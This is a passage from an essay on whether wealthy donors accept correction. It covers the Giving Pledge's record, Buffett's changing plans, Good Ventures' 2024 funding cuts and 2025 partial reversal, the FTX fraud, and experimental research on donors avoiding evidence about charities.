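A donor could go further and sign a contract to give half of her wealth wherever a named evaluator recommends. A court could then enforce both the amount and the rule for choosing recipients. But the contract would also bind her to the evaluator's mistakes, like those in GiveWell's old figures for malaria deaths in Chad. A promise to follow the best evidence, with freedom to change evaluators, is harder to enforce but safer.

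Buffett's own pledge shows how much a donor can change while keeping to the promised amount. He promised more than 99% of his wealth and kept to that amount until he died on 1 December 2026, but he changed nearly everything else. In his 2010 letter, he ruled out endowments and said the proceeds of all his shares would be spent on philanthropy within ten years after his estate was settled. At that time, most of his gifts went to the Gates Foundation.

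He then changed his plan twice in his last two years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*). In 2024 he said that a new trust would receive the rest of his fortune and that his three children would have about ten years to give it away, by unanimous agreement. In July 2026 he said that all his remaining shares would go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. His midyear gift went only to those four. The Gates Foundation got nothing, although he had once made it what Lake (2026) calls a lifetime pledge in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*. Hanson (2026) points out in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* that the new deadline is for handing over the shares, not for spending the money. The foundations could therefore hold on to the money for much longer than the 2010 letter allowed.

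The Giving Pledge doesn't specify recipients or set deadlines for spending, so Buffett didn't break it by redirecting money from the Gates Foundation to four other foundations. He said he made the change because his children were ready to distribute the money. That may be a good reason, but it isn't a judgment about whether the four foundations will do more good with the money than the Gates Foundation would have.

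### How many signers have kept the promise

The Giving Pledge names some signers who have given generously but publishes no full tally. The fullest one comes from critics, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), who wrote *The Giving Pledge at 15* for the Institute for Policy Studies, a research centre that works on inequality and wants tighter rules on how the rich give. They concentrated on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, and pieced together their giving from foundations' tax returns, press releases and the donors' own announcements. They then divided each signer's total giving by the sum of that giving and the signer's current wealth. Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given away about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, which comes to 62%.

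Of the 57 U.S. households that signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, 43 had at least one living member in 2025, and 32 of those were still billionaires. Among the 32, only the Arnolds had given away more than half their wealth, and the average was 17.8%. Twenty-nine were richer than when they signed, and the group's combined wealth had grown 283%, or 166% after inflation. Collins and colleagues describe this as almost 19% a year, but they seem to have divided 283 by the 15 years without compounding. The compound rate is a little over 9% a year, which is still faster than most of these donors were giving.

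Buffett said in 2010 that he would give away about 4% of his remaining shares each year. A donor who does this gets richer in any year when the shares rise by more than about 4.2%. Buffett had about $43 billion in 2006, judging by the study's figures. By Hanson's account, he then gave away at least $66 billion, roughly one and a half times his 2006 wealth, and died with about $157 billion. By the study's formula, he had given 30%.

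The study makes the pledge look worse than it is because its main count leaves out the 11 living signers who were no longer billionaires. By its own estimate, seven of them had dropped below a billion largely because of their giving, so a count restricted to current billionaires will tend to miss those who gave the most.

The formula also counts an old gift at its original value while the money a donor kept keeps growing. Suppose a donor with $10 billion signed in 2010, gave away $5 billion that day and nothing afterwards, and the remaining $5 billion grew as fast as the group's wealth did. She would now have about $19 billion, and the formula would give her a score of 21%. She could reasonably say she had kept her promise on the first day. The pledge's wording is ambiguous, because "the majority of their wealth" could mean their wealth at signing or at death.

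Signers may give through their wills, so a living signer who has given 18% so far has not broken the pledge. The figures for living signers show how few have fulfilled it and how much now depends on their estates.

Collins and colleagues recognise that signers who have died are a better test of the pledge. Of 22 American signers who had died, whatever year they signed, eight had given away at least half their wealth, counting bequests. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole fortune of $8 billion while he was alive. Thirteen had given less than half, although some of their estates were still unsettled. On average, the 22 had given 43%.

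These figures are rough. The counts of eight and 13 add up to 21, not 22, and the study reports a combined wealth of $59 billion for the 14 original signers who died, more than the $43.4 billion it reports for all 22. Even if the missing signer kept the promise, more than half of the 22 had fallen short when the researchers counted.

Lake (2026) reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* that a Giving Pledge spokesperson called the study misleading because it excluded gifts to foundations. But the study includes those gifts. They make up about $164 billion of the $206 billion that it estimates the original signers have given, and the Arnolds passed the halfway mark mostly through gifts to their own foundation.

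A fairer criticism is that the data are incomplete, as Collins and colleagues concede. They can't see most gifts to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give a donor the tax deduction now and let her choose the charities later. Some signers also prefer to give privately. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, but hidden gifts would have to be enormous to raise the average from 18% to 50%.

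The researchers object to foundations mainly because money can sit in them for decades. American law requires a private foundation to pay out only about 5% of its assets a year. Foundations set up by the living original signers paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023, so they were not simply hoarding money, though they still held $120 billion.

Taryn Jensen, the interim head of the Giving Pledge, defended it differently in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). She said many signers had met their commitments, others were working towards them, and the pledge had helped build norms in its early years, when few existed. The pledge could have built norms even if many signers fail to meet their commitments, since a billionaire who never signs might still give more because others signed. But there is little evidence that it did. About 14% of American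 billionaires had signed by the end of 2010, and the share is now a little under 13%.

### Signers who leave

Four people signed the pledge in 2024 and 14 in 2025, by Angelo's count, compared with more than a hundred in its first five years. A few signers have also backed away. The pledge letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the website in 2024 without any public explanation. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures that the pledge does not cover. Nobody had the power to refuse the change, and as far as an outsider can tell, the only consequence for him was some unfriendly coverage.

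The investor Peter Thiel told *The New York Times* that he had privately encouraged about a dozen signers to withdraw, and that most of those he had spoken to at least regretted signing. This is his own account, and Angelo names nobody who left because of him. He warned one of the people he lobbied, Elon Musk, that the money would end up with left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates. According to Thiel in Coacci (2025), *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*, Musk asked whether he was supposed to give it to his children instead.

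The Gates Foundation hosts the Giving Pledge, but the pledge does not collect or distribute money, and each signer chooses the recipients. Thiel's warning is therefore mistaken, since Musk could satisfy the pledge by funding only causes that Thiel likes.

Armstrong has a better-founded worry, which *Billionaire Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong says most charities are 'net negative'* (Lake, 2026) reports from a podcast. He said he feared that an ideology would take over any foundation he created, and that Henry Ford would be horrified by what the Ford Foundation does now. This can happen to any donor who gives money to an institution that outlives him. Pledging an amount does nothing to prevent it, though a legally binding principle might. But Armstrong wants to stay in control, and he would be unlikely to accept a principle that let other people tell him he was wrong.

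Thiel's campaign also weakens the effect of publicity, which is supposed to hold signers to their word. Publicity discourages a donor from breaking a promise only if the people whose opinion matters to him disapprove. If a signer's friends would congratulate him for leaving, publicity no longer holds him to the pledge and may even push him to leave. Some signers feel pressure the other way from their heirs, who have no formal power over the promise but are harder to ignore than a think tank. In *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge* (Fore, 2026), Katherine Lorenz, who leads the pledge's group for signers' children and grandchildren, says she sees more of them pushing their parents to give more and to give faster.

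Leaving means something different for a member of Giving What We Can, because the promise falls due every year. A billionaire who gives nothing for a decade may still keep the Giving Pledge, but a member who stops giving in the middle of her career has broken hers. If she stops because she has retired, she has fulfilled it. A fall in the number of members who are giving could therefore reflect retirements as well as broken pledges, and a useful figure would separate the two. Similarly, the total promised through Founders Pledge is not all money on its way to charity, because many of the founders' companies will never sell for much.

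### George Soros, who never signed

The investor George Soros has never signed the Giving Pledge. Lake reports that he has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984, and that *Forbes* estimates he has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett. Like most signers, he gives through his own foundations, the Open Society Foundations, but much of the money has been passed on to others, $21 billion by 2024 according to *Forbes*.

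Donors can evidently give on the largest scale without a pledge, as Soros did, and the record of the signers shows that signing does not guarantee such giving. His example can't show whether pledges raise giving on average, because he is one man and is mentioned precisely because he gave so much. That would require knowing what signers would have given if they had never signed. Buffett had committed all his Berkshire Hathaway stock to philanthropy in 2006, four years before the Giving Pledge existed, so signing probably changed little about his own giving, whatever its effect on the people he recruited. Other signers were presumably also more inclined to give than the billionaires who turned him down, so a simple comparison of signers with everyone else would overstate the pledge's effect.

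Soros's giving also shows that generosity and openness to correction are separate. He was born in Budapest in 1930 and survived the Nazi occupation with false papers, and he has always explained his giving by that history. His foundations support democracy, human rights and social reform. Signing the Giving Pledge would not have required him to do anything he was not already doing. A promise to fund whatever turned out to do the most good might have taken some of the money away from those causes, and he might well have refused to make it.

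## What donors do when the advice is unwelcome

It is easier to judge whether advisers can correct a donor when they disagree with her, but these disagreements rarely become public because advisers have good reason to keep them private. Good Ventures is a partial exception. In June 2024 it stopped following some of the advice of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and published a statement about it. When readers of a forum for effective altruists asked why, Moskovitz answered many of them himself.

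### The 2024 withdrawal

Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", meaning narrower lines of work within the fields it funded. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grants overall and less than 10% in any one field. It also no longer planned, by default, to enter new causes in the near term. The donors said that they, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision. They thought it very likely that they were leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

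The sums were modest by Good Ventures' standards. According to Berger, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 after growing by more than 50%, so the 2024 total was probably around $650 million. Five percent of that is about $30 million a year, not counting any new causes that Good Ventures would otherwise have entered. But a small part of one donor's budget can be most of the money in a neglected field. Berger announced the news on the forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), where he apologised to the groups that had lost grants and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

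Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving. One reader listed wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and, less certainly, gene editing. Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* confirms that Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund work on wild animals. According to a reply on the forum, the total budget for farm animals stayed the same, so money for shrimp would go to other farmed animals.

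The clearest case of a donor refusing advice concerns digital minds. Berger wrote that his staff had wanted to explore the field and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The donors had accepted the advice on wild animals and invertebrates for a while before changing their minds.

The refusal also changed later advice. Berger said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for recommending grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited time and energy. An adviser who does this drops some proposals before the donor sees them, so a count of the donor's refusals would miss them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thought staff had become wary in this way. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions seemed to be having a chilling effect, but wrote that he had not intended one and would try to reduce it.

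### Moskovitz's reasons

The official explanation was that each new cause took a lot of time and energy from the leaders of Good Ventures, who wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on. On the forum, one reader called limited capacity a euphemism and asked why Good Ventures didn't just admit that it was unconvinced. Habryka guessed that the couple doubted the value of the work and also disliked causes that were weird or could hurt their reputation. He had a stake in the matter, because he understood that Lightcone could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy.

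Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all these areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his worry. Funding something also took energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress, and these limited him more than money did. Another reader pointed out that most of the past year's bad press for effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding, especially on AI risk, so the areas it cut were an odd choice if reputation was the main concern.

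A more sympathetic reader suggested that Moskovitz didn't want to keep paying for things he didn't endorse, because he felt responsible for the consequences. Moskovitz said this was part of the reason.

Much of the argument came from readers looking for one reason behind several decisions, but Moskovitz gave different reasons for different areas. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and was not persuaded that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He thought he could still be convinced, but would rather see someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

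He had no moral objection to research on digital minds, and wrote that he saw such minds as "within the circle of moral concern". He first explained that the research encourages people to think that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He then withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He still hoped another funder would pay for the research and explain it publicly while he concentrated on AI safety.

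Moskovitz cut off some groups around LessWrong because he had lost trust. The rationalists, as its community is known, try to follow arguments wherever they lead and to judge an idea separately from whatever else its author believes. Moskovitz thought that in practice this made room for people with fringe opinions he did not want to support. At first he tried to cut only particular grants, but he could not tell when approving a grant whether he would later regret it. He had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust by default, and he added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." Habryka called the result a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz answered that he had needed to cut broadly to remove enough of the areas causing trouble.

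Limited attention can be a good reason for a donor who wants to do the most good to refuse advice. Suppose a million dollars does two units of good for insects and one unit for chickens. Moving the money from insects to chickens loses one unit. But if the move frees enough of Moskovitz's attention to make $50 million of AI grants 3% better, and those grants do one unit of good per million dollars, it gains 1.5 units. He should then refuse the advice to fund insects, even though it is correct that the money does more good there.

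Moskovitz's comments about the rationalists fit this calculation less well. He decided he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than remain responsible for that community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). His words suggest that he would have refused the grants even if his advisers had convinced him they were worthwhile. They don't prove that he knowingly chose to do less good, because a grant can have positive expected value and still be worse than another use of the money.

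Habryka proposed saving the time by letting Open Philanthropy judge whether a group helped with AI risk. But Moskovitz still felt responsible for the grantees, and he did not want to learn that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Most people would recognise that feeling, and few would think that enough overall good excuses paying for anything at all. But this feeling limits correction, because better evidence that the grants reduce AI risk would not remove it.

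The same donors readily let GiveWell choose malaria grants, since funders of such grants rarely have to defend a stranger's opinions. How much these donors defer to an adviser seems to depend on how much a mistake would hurt them, as well as on how much the adviser knows.

Moskovitz's refusal also came after years of agreeing to one small addition after another. He wrote that he had deferred for a long time, until it became too much, and that he had failed to predict how each additional area would affect him. A donor's record of taking advice is therefore an uncertain guide to whether he will keep taking it.

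### The partial reversal in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger added a note to the forum discussion saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors.

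Moskovitz gave no reason for the reversal. He had never disputed that digital minds might matter, so a new moral argument was probably not the cause. He may have changed his mind because, by that autumn, he had less reason to worry about being alone in funding a strange cause. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy had announced a consortium with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures to pay for fellowships and applied projects on AI sentience. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025) notes that 22 of the 123 pages Anthropic published about its Claude 4 model dealt with whether the model might matter morally. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Moskovitz's 2024 request for more funders to share the costs.

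Berger's note did not mention insects, shrimp or wild animals, but other donors could help in those areas too. The Navigation Fund, for example, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026 after the research group lost Good Ventures' support.

### Tuna and the case for AI safety

By Tuna's account, accumulating evidence and colleagues she trusted persuaded her of the case for AI safety after the funding had already begun. This reversed the pattern in the areas that Good Ventures left, where it gave for years and then stopped. She told Stanford PACS that she felt no less urgency about global health, particularly as major institutions pulled back.

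Asked how her views on running a philanthropy had changed, she said she had mainly become more convinced that the people who understand a problem best should set the direction, even when it takes the organisation into areas that feel less intuitive to her. By her account, she and Moskovitz relied on the judgment of people they trusted and gave them the freedom to act early.

This was a fairly mild test of her willingness to defer, since she had never opposed the AI work and her advisers had to overcome only a lack of enthusiasm. The advice probably cost other causes little at first, because Open Philanthropy was still trying to find enough outstanding grants to reach Good Ventures' spending targets.

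The evidence that persuaded her was good, because colleagues had said years in advance that AI might advance quickly, and then it did. Berger, who gave advice on global health before he ran the whole organisation, went through the same change. At first he doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

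Fast progress makes the problem more pressing, but it does not show that the grants help. As evidence that they do, Berger points to results such as a summer programme for AI safety researchers, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. These figures measure people trained, and the effect on the danger from AI is much harder to see. Habryka thinks the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures is bad for the world, though he expected most readers to disagree.

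Good Ventures might not have made its early AI grants under the rule it adopted in 2024, which concentrates its giving on causes its leaders already believe in. The field was small and strange in 2015, so the foundation would have had some reason to pass, unless Moskovitz's enthusiasm had been enough for both him and Tuna. Tuna has warned other donors against giving only to causes close to them. She and Moskovitz support a much wider set of causes than most donors, but they too have begun to prefer the ones they feel strongly about.

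People who doubted the AI forecasts in 2015 could also be persuaded by watching new systems appear, but no comparable evidence will show Moskovitz how much an insect's pain should count relative to a pig's.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the limits of advice on giving

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and paid for the Future Fund, which funded the first AI contest. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Fund, had trained as a philosopher, and the philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of the Forethought essay on moral convergence, advised it. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was letting his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend FTX customers' deposits.

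A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had argued that he could have repaid his customers in full. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the court thought this did not matter, given the "robust" evidence of his role in the fraud. The court also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion.

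Bankman-Fried's fund offered to pay people who proved it wrong, so by most outward signs he was a donor who sought correction. But the offer covered only how the fund gave its money away. Under the contest rules, nobody could enter by arguing that the money belonged to FTX's customers, which was a far more important correction than any change to the fund's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

His advisers on giving were badly placed to find the fraud. They dealt with grant applications and arguments about risk, while the evidence was in the accounts of a private exchange. Professional investors in FTX had much more reason to look, and they missed it too. Still, an adviser can ask a new donor for audited accounts and find out whether anyone independent supervises the business. An adviser whose salary comes from the donor has little incentive to ask, and could lose the client by insisting.

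It was obvious that Bankman-Fried should have left the deposits alone. Some critics blame the habit of judging actions by their expected results, since a person who expects to repay the money and do great good with the profits may talk himself into taking it. That may be part of the explanation, but many people have committed fraud without being influenced by philosophy. Either way, good advice could not help because he did not submit the decision to anyone who might have objected.

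Any donor can legally limit advice to her giving and exclude how she makes her money. A factory owner might take excellent advice about giving away $10 million a year while her factory poisons a river. If the pollution does more harm than the gifts do good, her advisers have improved the less important part of what she does.

The failure also hurt other donors. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, it felt as though effective altruism was finally getting a variety of large funders, and that after FTX's collapse he became fixated on the lack of them. He complained that outsiders saw him as just another believer in Bankman-Fried's worldview. He did not say that this caused the 2024 cuts, but it probably made him less willing to answer for other people's choices.

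### Advice that a donor can switch off

Some critics of philanthropy would not be satisfied even by a donor who took every piece of advice. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale giving is an exercise of power. Rich donors turn private wealth into influence over public life, with help from the tax system, and the people affected can't vote them out or switch to a competitor. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings objects that even a gift that does a great deal of good can leave its recipients dependent on the donor's opinion of what is good for them. The philosopher Leif Wenar makes a related complaint about effective altruists in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), arguing that people who intervene in the lives of the poor should be accountable to them.

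On this view, correction that a donor can end at will does not replace accountability. An election result binds even a politician who hates it. Good Ventures, by contrast, ended its support for wild animal work by its own decision, and the groups that depended on it had no one to appeal to. Good Ventures and Berger apologised to them, but the apologies did not change the decision.

Formal independence only partly frees Coefficient Giving to give unwelcome advice, because an adviser with one main client has to care what the client will accept. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he had a vote on its board but did not control it, and that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders. In 2025, other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed, but Good Ventures still supplied most of it.

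Donors or their advisers may ask the people affected for their views and still decide what to do with the answers. GiveWell, for example, adopted only part of what poor people in Ghana and Kenya told its surveyors.

Berger's defence is that philanthropy should be free to back causes that would not win a majority vote. He told Smith that this is part of why Coefficient Giving funds so much global health work. Tuna made a similar point to Stanford PACS, saying that governments of wealthy countries respond mostly to their own constituents and that drug companies have little reason to develop treatments for the very poor. She also cited the research behind the birth control pill and the Green Revolution, which looked speculative when philanthropists paid for it.

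Reich himself accepts a version of this. He thinks foundations can justify their role in a democracy by trying long-term experiments that officials and companies would avoid, because the public can then judge the results and adopt what works.

Hens and people not yet born cannot vote, and a foundation that answered to the majority would probably do less for both. This is a strong defence of freeing foundations from majority control, but it doesn't justify freeing them from all accountability. A foundation could guarantee its grantees a period of notice, or let outsiders review its decisions to withdraw, without letting voters choose its causes.

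The events of 2024 also count against the defence in a way that Berger did not discuss. Good Ventures backed away from insects, wild animals and digital minds, causes with very little public support, though no voter or shareholder made it do so. The donors still faced critics, the press and their own worries, and Moskovitz found this tiring. A rich person is freer than a politician to fund unpopular causes, but has to be willing to keep putting up with the social consequences.

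Smith also suggested to Berger that American democracy, which made Silicon Valley's fortunes possible, may be falling apart while funders like Coefficient Giving do little about it. Berger answered that they do spend on the United States, but don't spend more because so many others already work on its problems. This is a sensible use of neglectedness as a criterion, but it would not satisfy a critic who objects that one couple's adviser gets to choose the criteria.

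A donor could give up control of the grants altogether. A reader on the forum suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum, with no conditions, to an independent body that would make its own grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. In his experience they do. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city still resent Moskovitz and his wife for backing Boudin, though Moskovitz says he did not vote for him. An unconditional gift would protect recipients if the donor had a change of heart, but it would not protect the donor from blame, which was a large part of what Moskovitz wanted to escape. He said he might return to the idea if it became impossible to attract other large funders.

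### Which advice the donors took

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of correction the advice called for and by what the donor did.

| Advice | Kind of correction | What the donor did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund AI safety | Evidential | Heeded from 2015, before Tuna felt the urgency |
| Fund insect welfare as well as chickens, cows and pigs | Largely moral, because it depends on how much an insect counts | Heeded for a time, then refused in 2024 |
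| Fund research on digital minds | Little needed, since Moskovitz already thought such minds could matter | Refused in 2024, open to it from October 2025 |
| Fund rationalist groups that work on AI risk | Evidential | Heeded for years, then refused some of them |
| Leave FTX customers' deposits alone | Neither, since the duty was obvious | Bankman-Fried kept the decision away from his advisers on giving |

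Tuna is the only donor here whose reluctance gave way and did not return, and the correction was evidential. These donors may also be open to moral correction, since they funded farm animal welfare throughout, and the case for it depends on a moral judgment about hens that their advisers had once declined to make. Moskovitz's doubts began with insects, where both the facts and the values are less certain.

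Moskovitz accepted that the work on digital minds and with the rationalist groups might well do good, but he no longer wanted to be the person who answered for it. A better argument from Open Philanthropy would have made little difference, but other donors willing to share the responsibility might have.

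## Which donors want to be corrected

Moskovitz stopped taking some of the advice he had paid for, but he had asked for it, followed it for years and then explained himself in public. Most donors never ask for advice. Tuna thinks they lack help, while Moorhouse and MacAskill think they lack the desire. Economists and psychologists have tested something close to this disagreement by giving people evidence about charities and watching whether they use it, though most of the people they tested were not rich.

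### Why a generous person might avoid learning

Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity each year, but in a 2012 survey only 3% of donors claimed to have researched which charities were more effective. The true share was probably lower, because the survey over-represented wealthier donors. These figures come from *A theory of good intentions* (2020) by Paul Niehaus, an economist who co-founded GiveDirectly. He notes that the Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, ended a $12 million effort to promote evidence-based giving because most donors weren't looking for evidence.

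Part of the explanation is that research takes time, and a person giving $50 may reasonably not bother. Another part, according to Niehaus, is that some donors enjoy believing they have helped, and they can go on believing it as long as nothing contradicts them.

In his model, a donor who sponsors a child abroad never meets the child. Call the facts she doesn't know θ, such as whether the child is in school. She may get some information s₁ before she gives. She then chooses a gift d, and may get more information s₂ afterwards. Her payoff is

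u(d) + E[v(d, θ)]

Here u(d) is how the gift affects her own comfort, and v(d, θ) is the satisfaction she takes in how the child is doing. E means the average over what she believes about θ. In a standard model her beliefs would follow the true probabilities. Niehaus lets her believe whatever she likes, as long as her information hasn't ruled it out. After giving, she therefore settles on the happiest story still available, and her satisfaction becomes

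v̄(d, s₁, s₂) = the largest v(d, θ) among all θ still possible given s₁ and s₂

The child's own payoff, w(d, θ), depends on what really happened.

Suppose a sponsored child who stays in school is worth 10 to the donor and one who drops out is worth 2, and each is equally likely. With no news, she believes the child is in school and gets 10. If the charity sends truthful letters, she gets 10 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 6. The letters come after she has given, so they can't improve her gift, and they lower her average payoff by 4. Niehaus proves that, in general, more informative feedback after a gift never raises the donor's expected payoff and can lower it.

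Before the gift, though, she wants to learn only what she will have to learn later anyway. If the letters are coming, she would like to know now whether the school is any good, so that she can choose a programme less likely to disappoint her. But if none are coming, a warning about the school can only spoil a pleasant belief.

This suggests that a donor may want advice more if she arranges to hear how her grants turned out, because that gives her a selfish reason to choose them well. But the laboratory evidence on this is confusing. Niehaus cites as support an experiment in which people who expected feedback made less effort to learn beforehand, which is the opposite of what his model predicts.

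Honest information doesn't always help the recipients either. Niehaus gives the example of a donor choosing between livestock and bed nets for a poor family. She picks livestock because it might do a great deal of good, even if nets are the better bet. An evaluation that settled the question could improve her choice, but it could also make her give less. Niehaus separates the two effects:

change in good done = E[(r₂ − r₁) × D₂] + E[r₁ × (D₂ − D₁)]

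Here r₁ is the true return on the cause she would have chosen without the evaluation, r₂ is the return on the best cause, and D₁ and D₂ are the amounts she gives before and after learning the truth. The first term is the gain in accuracy, and the second is the loss from discouragement.

Suppose livestock has a 10% chance of doing five units of good per dollar and a 90% chance of doing one, while nets certainly do two. The donor has $100,000. She would give $80,000 to a charity she thought did five units per dollar and $50,000 to one she thought did two. (These amounts follow from the model if she values what she keeps, in thousands of dollars, at 100 times its natural logarithm.) Without an evaluation, she assumes the best about livestock and gives it $80,000, which does 112,000 units of good on average. With an evaluation, she usually learns that livestock does only one unit per dollar and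 gives $50,000 to nets instead. The average rises to 130,000 units, because accuracy adds 45,000 by moving her gift to nets and discouragement subtracts 27,000 by making the gift smaller.

If nets did only 1.25 units per dollar, the bad news about livestock would cut her gift to $20,000. The evaluation would then reduce the average good done from 112,000 units to 62,500. Niehaus thinks this may explain why people who know that their charity's project doesn't work hesitate to say so. They may be right that admitting it would dry up support for the whole field.

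Charities that want to raise as much as possible face a similar choice about what to tell donors. If a donor likes to think that her gift made a large difference, the charity should keep quiet about results, since she already assumes the best. If she gives out of guilt, she prefers to believe that the need is small and that help is useless, and the charity should correct her on both. A donor who only wants recipients to be well off will tend to underestimate their need and overestimate the charity's effectiveness. The charity should therefore show her starving children and say little about what her money achieves, as much charity advertising does.

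Niehaus treats the donor's values as fixed, so his model covers only evidential correction. Moral correction probably works similarly, because someone who has given to her old school for 20 years would find it unpleasant to be persuaded that distant children matter just as much.

### Information for the asking

People do not always use evidence about charities when someone offers it to them, so the effort of finding it is not the only obstacle. *Making an impact?* (Metzger and Günther, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which people deciding whether to donate to an international aid organisation could first get information about the gift's effect on recipients' welfare, the organisation's administrative costs or the type of person who would benefit. On average, only 29% made an informed decision, according to Metzger's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The Relevance of Aid Effectiveness for Private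 and Public Donors*, where the experiment first appeared. Participants asked most often about the type of recipient and least often about the effect on welfare.

Learning the exact effect did not significantly change how much people gave on average. They gave more after learning who would benefit and less after learning the administrative costs. Metzger and Günther conclude that participants did not understand the information about welfare, did not trust it or did not care about it. The experiment doesn't show which, and an adviser would respond to each very differently. A donor who doesn't trust a number might come to trust GiveWell, but better numbers won't help if she doesn't care.

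Metzger also tested whether people stay ignorant to have an excuse for not giving. Some apparently did, since participants with little concern for others were more likely to skip the information and gave less. But half of those who skipped it were generous people who donated anyway. They look more like Niehaus's donor, who gives freely and would rather not check.

Metzger's thesis also examines a professional funder, the German development bank KfW, which rates the effectiveness of its own drinking water projects after they end. She compared those ratings with data on the water supply. Both should measure whether people got enough safe water, but they were only weakly related. So an institution that asks for feedback can still learn little from it about its results.

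In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood (2017) tested fundraising letters on existing donors to Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. All the letters told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some also included scientific evidence of the programme's impact. On average, the evidence had no effect. People who had given large amounts before became more likely to give and gave more, while people who had given small amounts became less likely to give. Karlan and Wood suggest that some donors give for the warm feeling, which analysis spoils, while others give because they want the recipients to be better off.

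This is encouraging about large donors, but the letters contained good news about a charity they already supported. Giving more after reading that it works is natural, so it isn't a hard test of openness to correction. A harder test would be a letter saying that the programme had failed and another charity's was better, but a charity is unlikely to send one.

### Ratings for charities and ratings for stocks

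*Impediments to effective altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the harder test. Its five studies examine whether people choose the more effective charity when the options serve different causes. Earlier experiments had found that people choose the more effective option within a single cause when they can compare two side by side, such as saving one child or eight from the same disease. Those results suggested that better information should fix much of the problem.

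In the first, 126 people rated from 1 to 7 how much various choices should depend on personal taste instead of objective measures. Medical treatments scored 3.42 and investments 3.74. Charities scored 4.85, about the same as restaurants at 4.74, and only works of art scored higher.

The second study asked 404 people about a woman named Mary who was choosing between two charities. For each $100, one could feed five African children for a month, and the other could give a homeless person in her community two hours of job training. When Mary felt an emotional connection to her local community, participants on average recognized that the African charity would do more good but still thought she should give to the local one.

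The third study compared charities with stocks by asking each of 401 people to imagine having $250 either to donate or to invest. They used a website, described as extremely accurate, that rated 18 options from 70 to 100. The charities and stocks had the same names and the same six categories, such as food and housing. About half of the investors picked the top-rated option, but only a third of the donors did. The table includes two follow-up experiments.

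| Set-up | People | Chose top-rated charity | Chose top-rated stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 options, sorted as the person liked | 401 | 32.2% | 50.3% |
| Options sorted by category | 224 | 22.0% | 51.3% |
| Only three options | 201 | 46% | 64% |

Berman and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. Donors thought it more possible to rate charities objectively than investors thought it was to rate stocks, and they did not feel significantly better informed than investors. The greater weight donors gave to their own preferences explained how they sorted the options, while their stronger desire to make the choice themselves did not. In another follow-up, more people picked the top option when the ratings ran from 0 to 100 than when they ran from 75 to 100, but the gap between charities and stocks remained.

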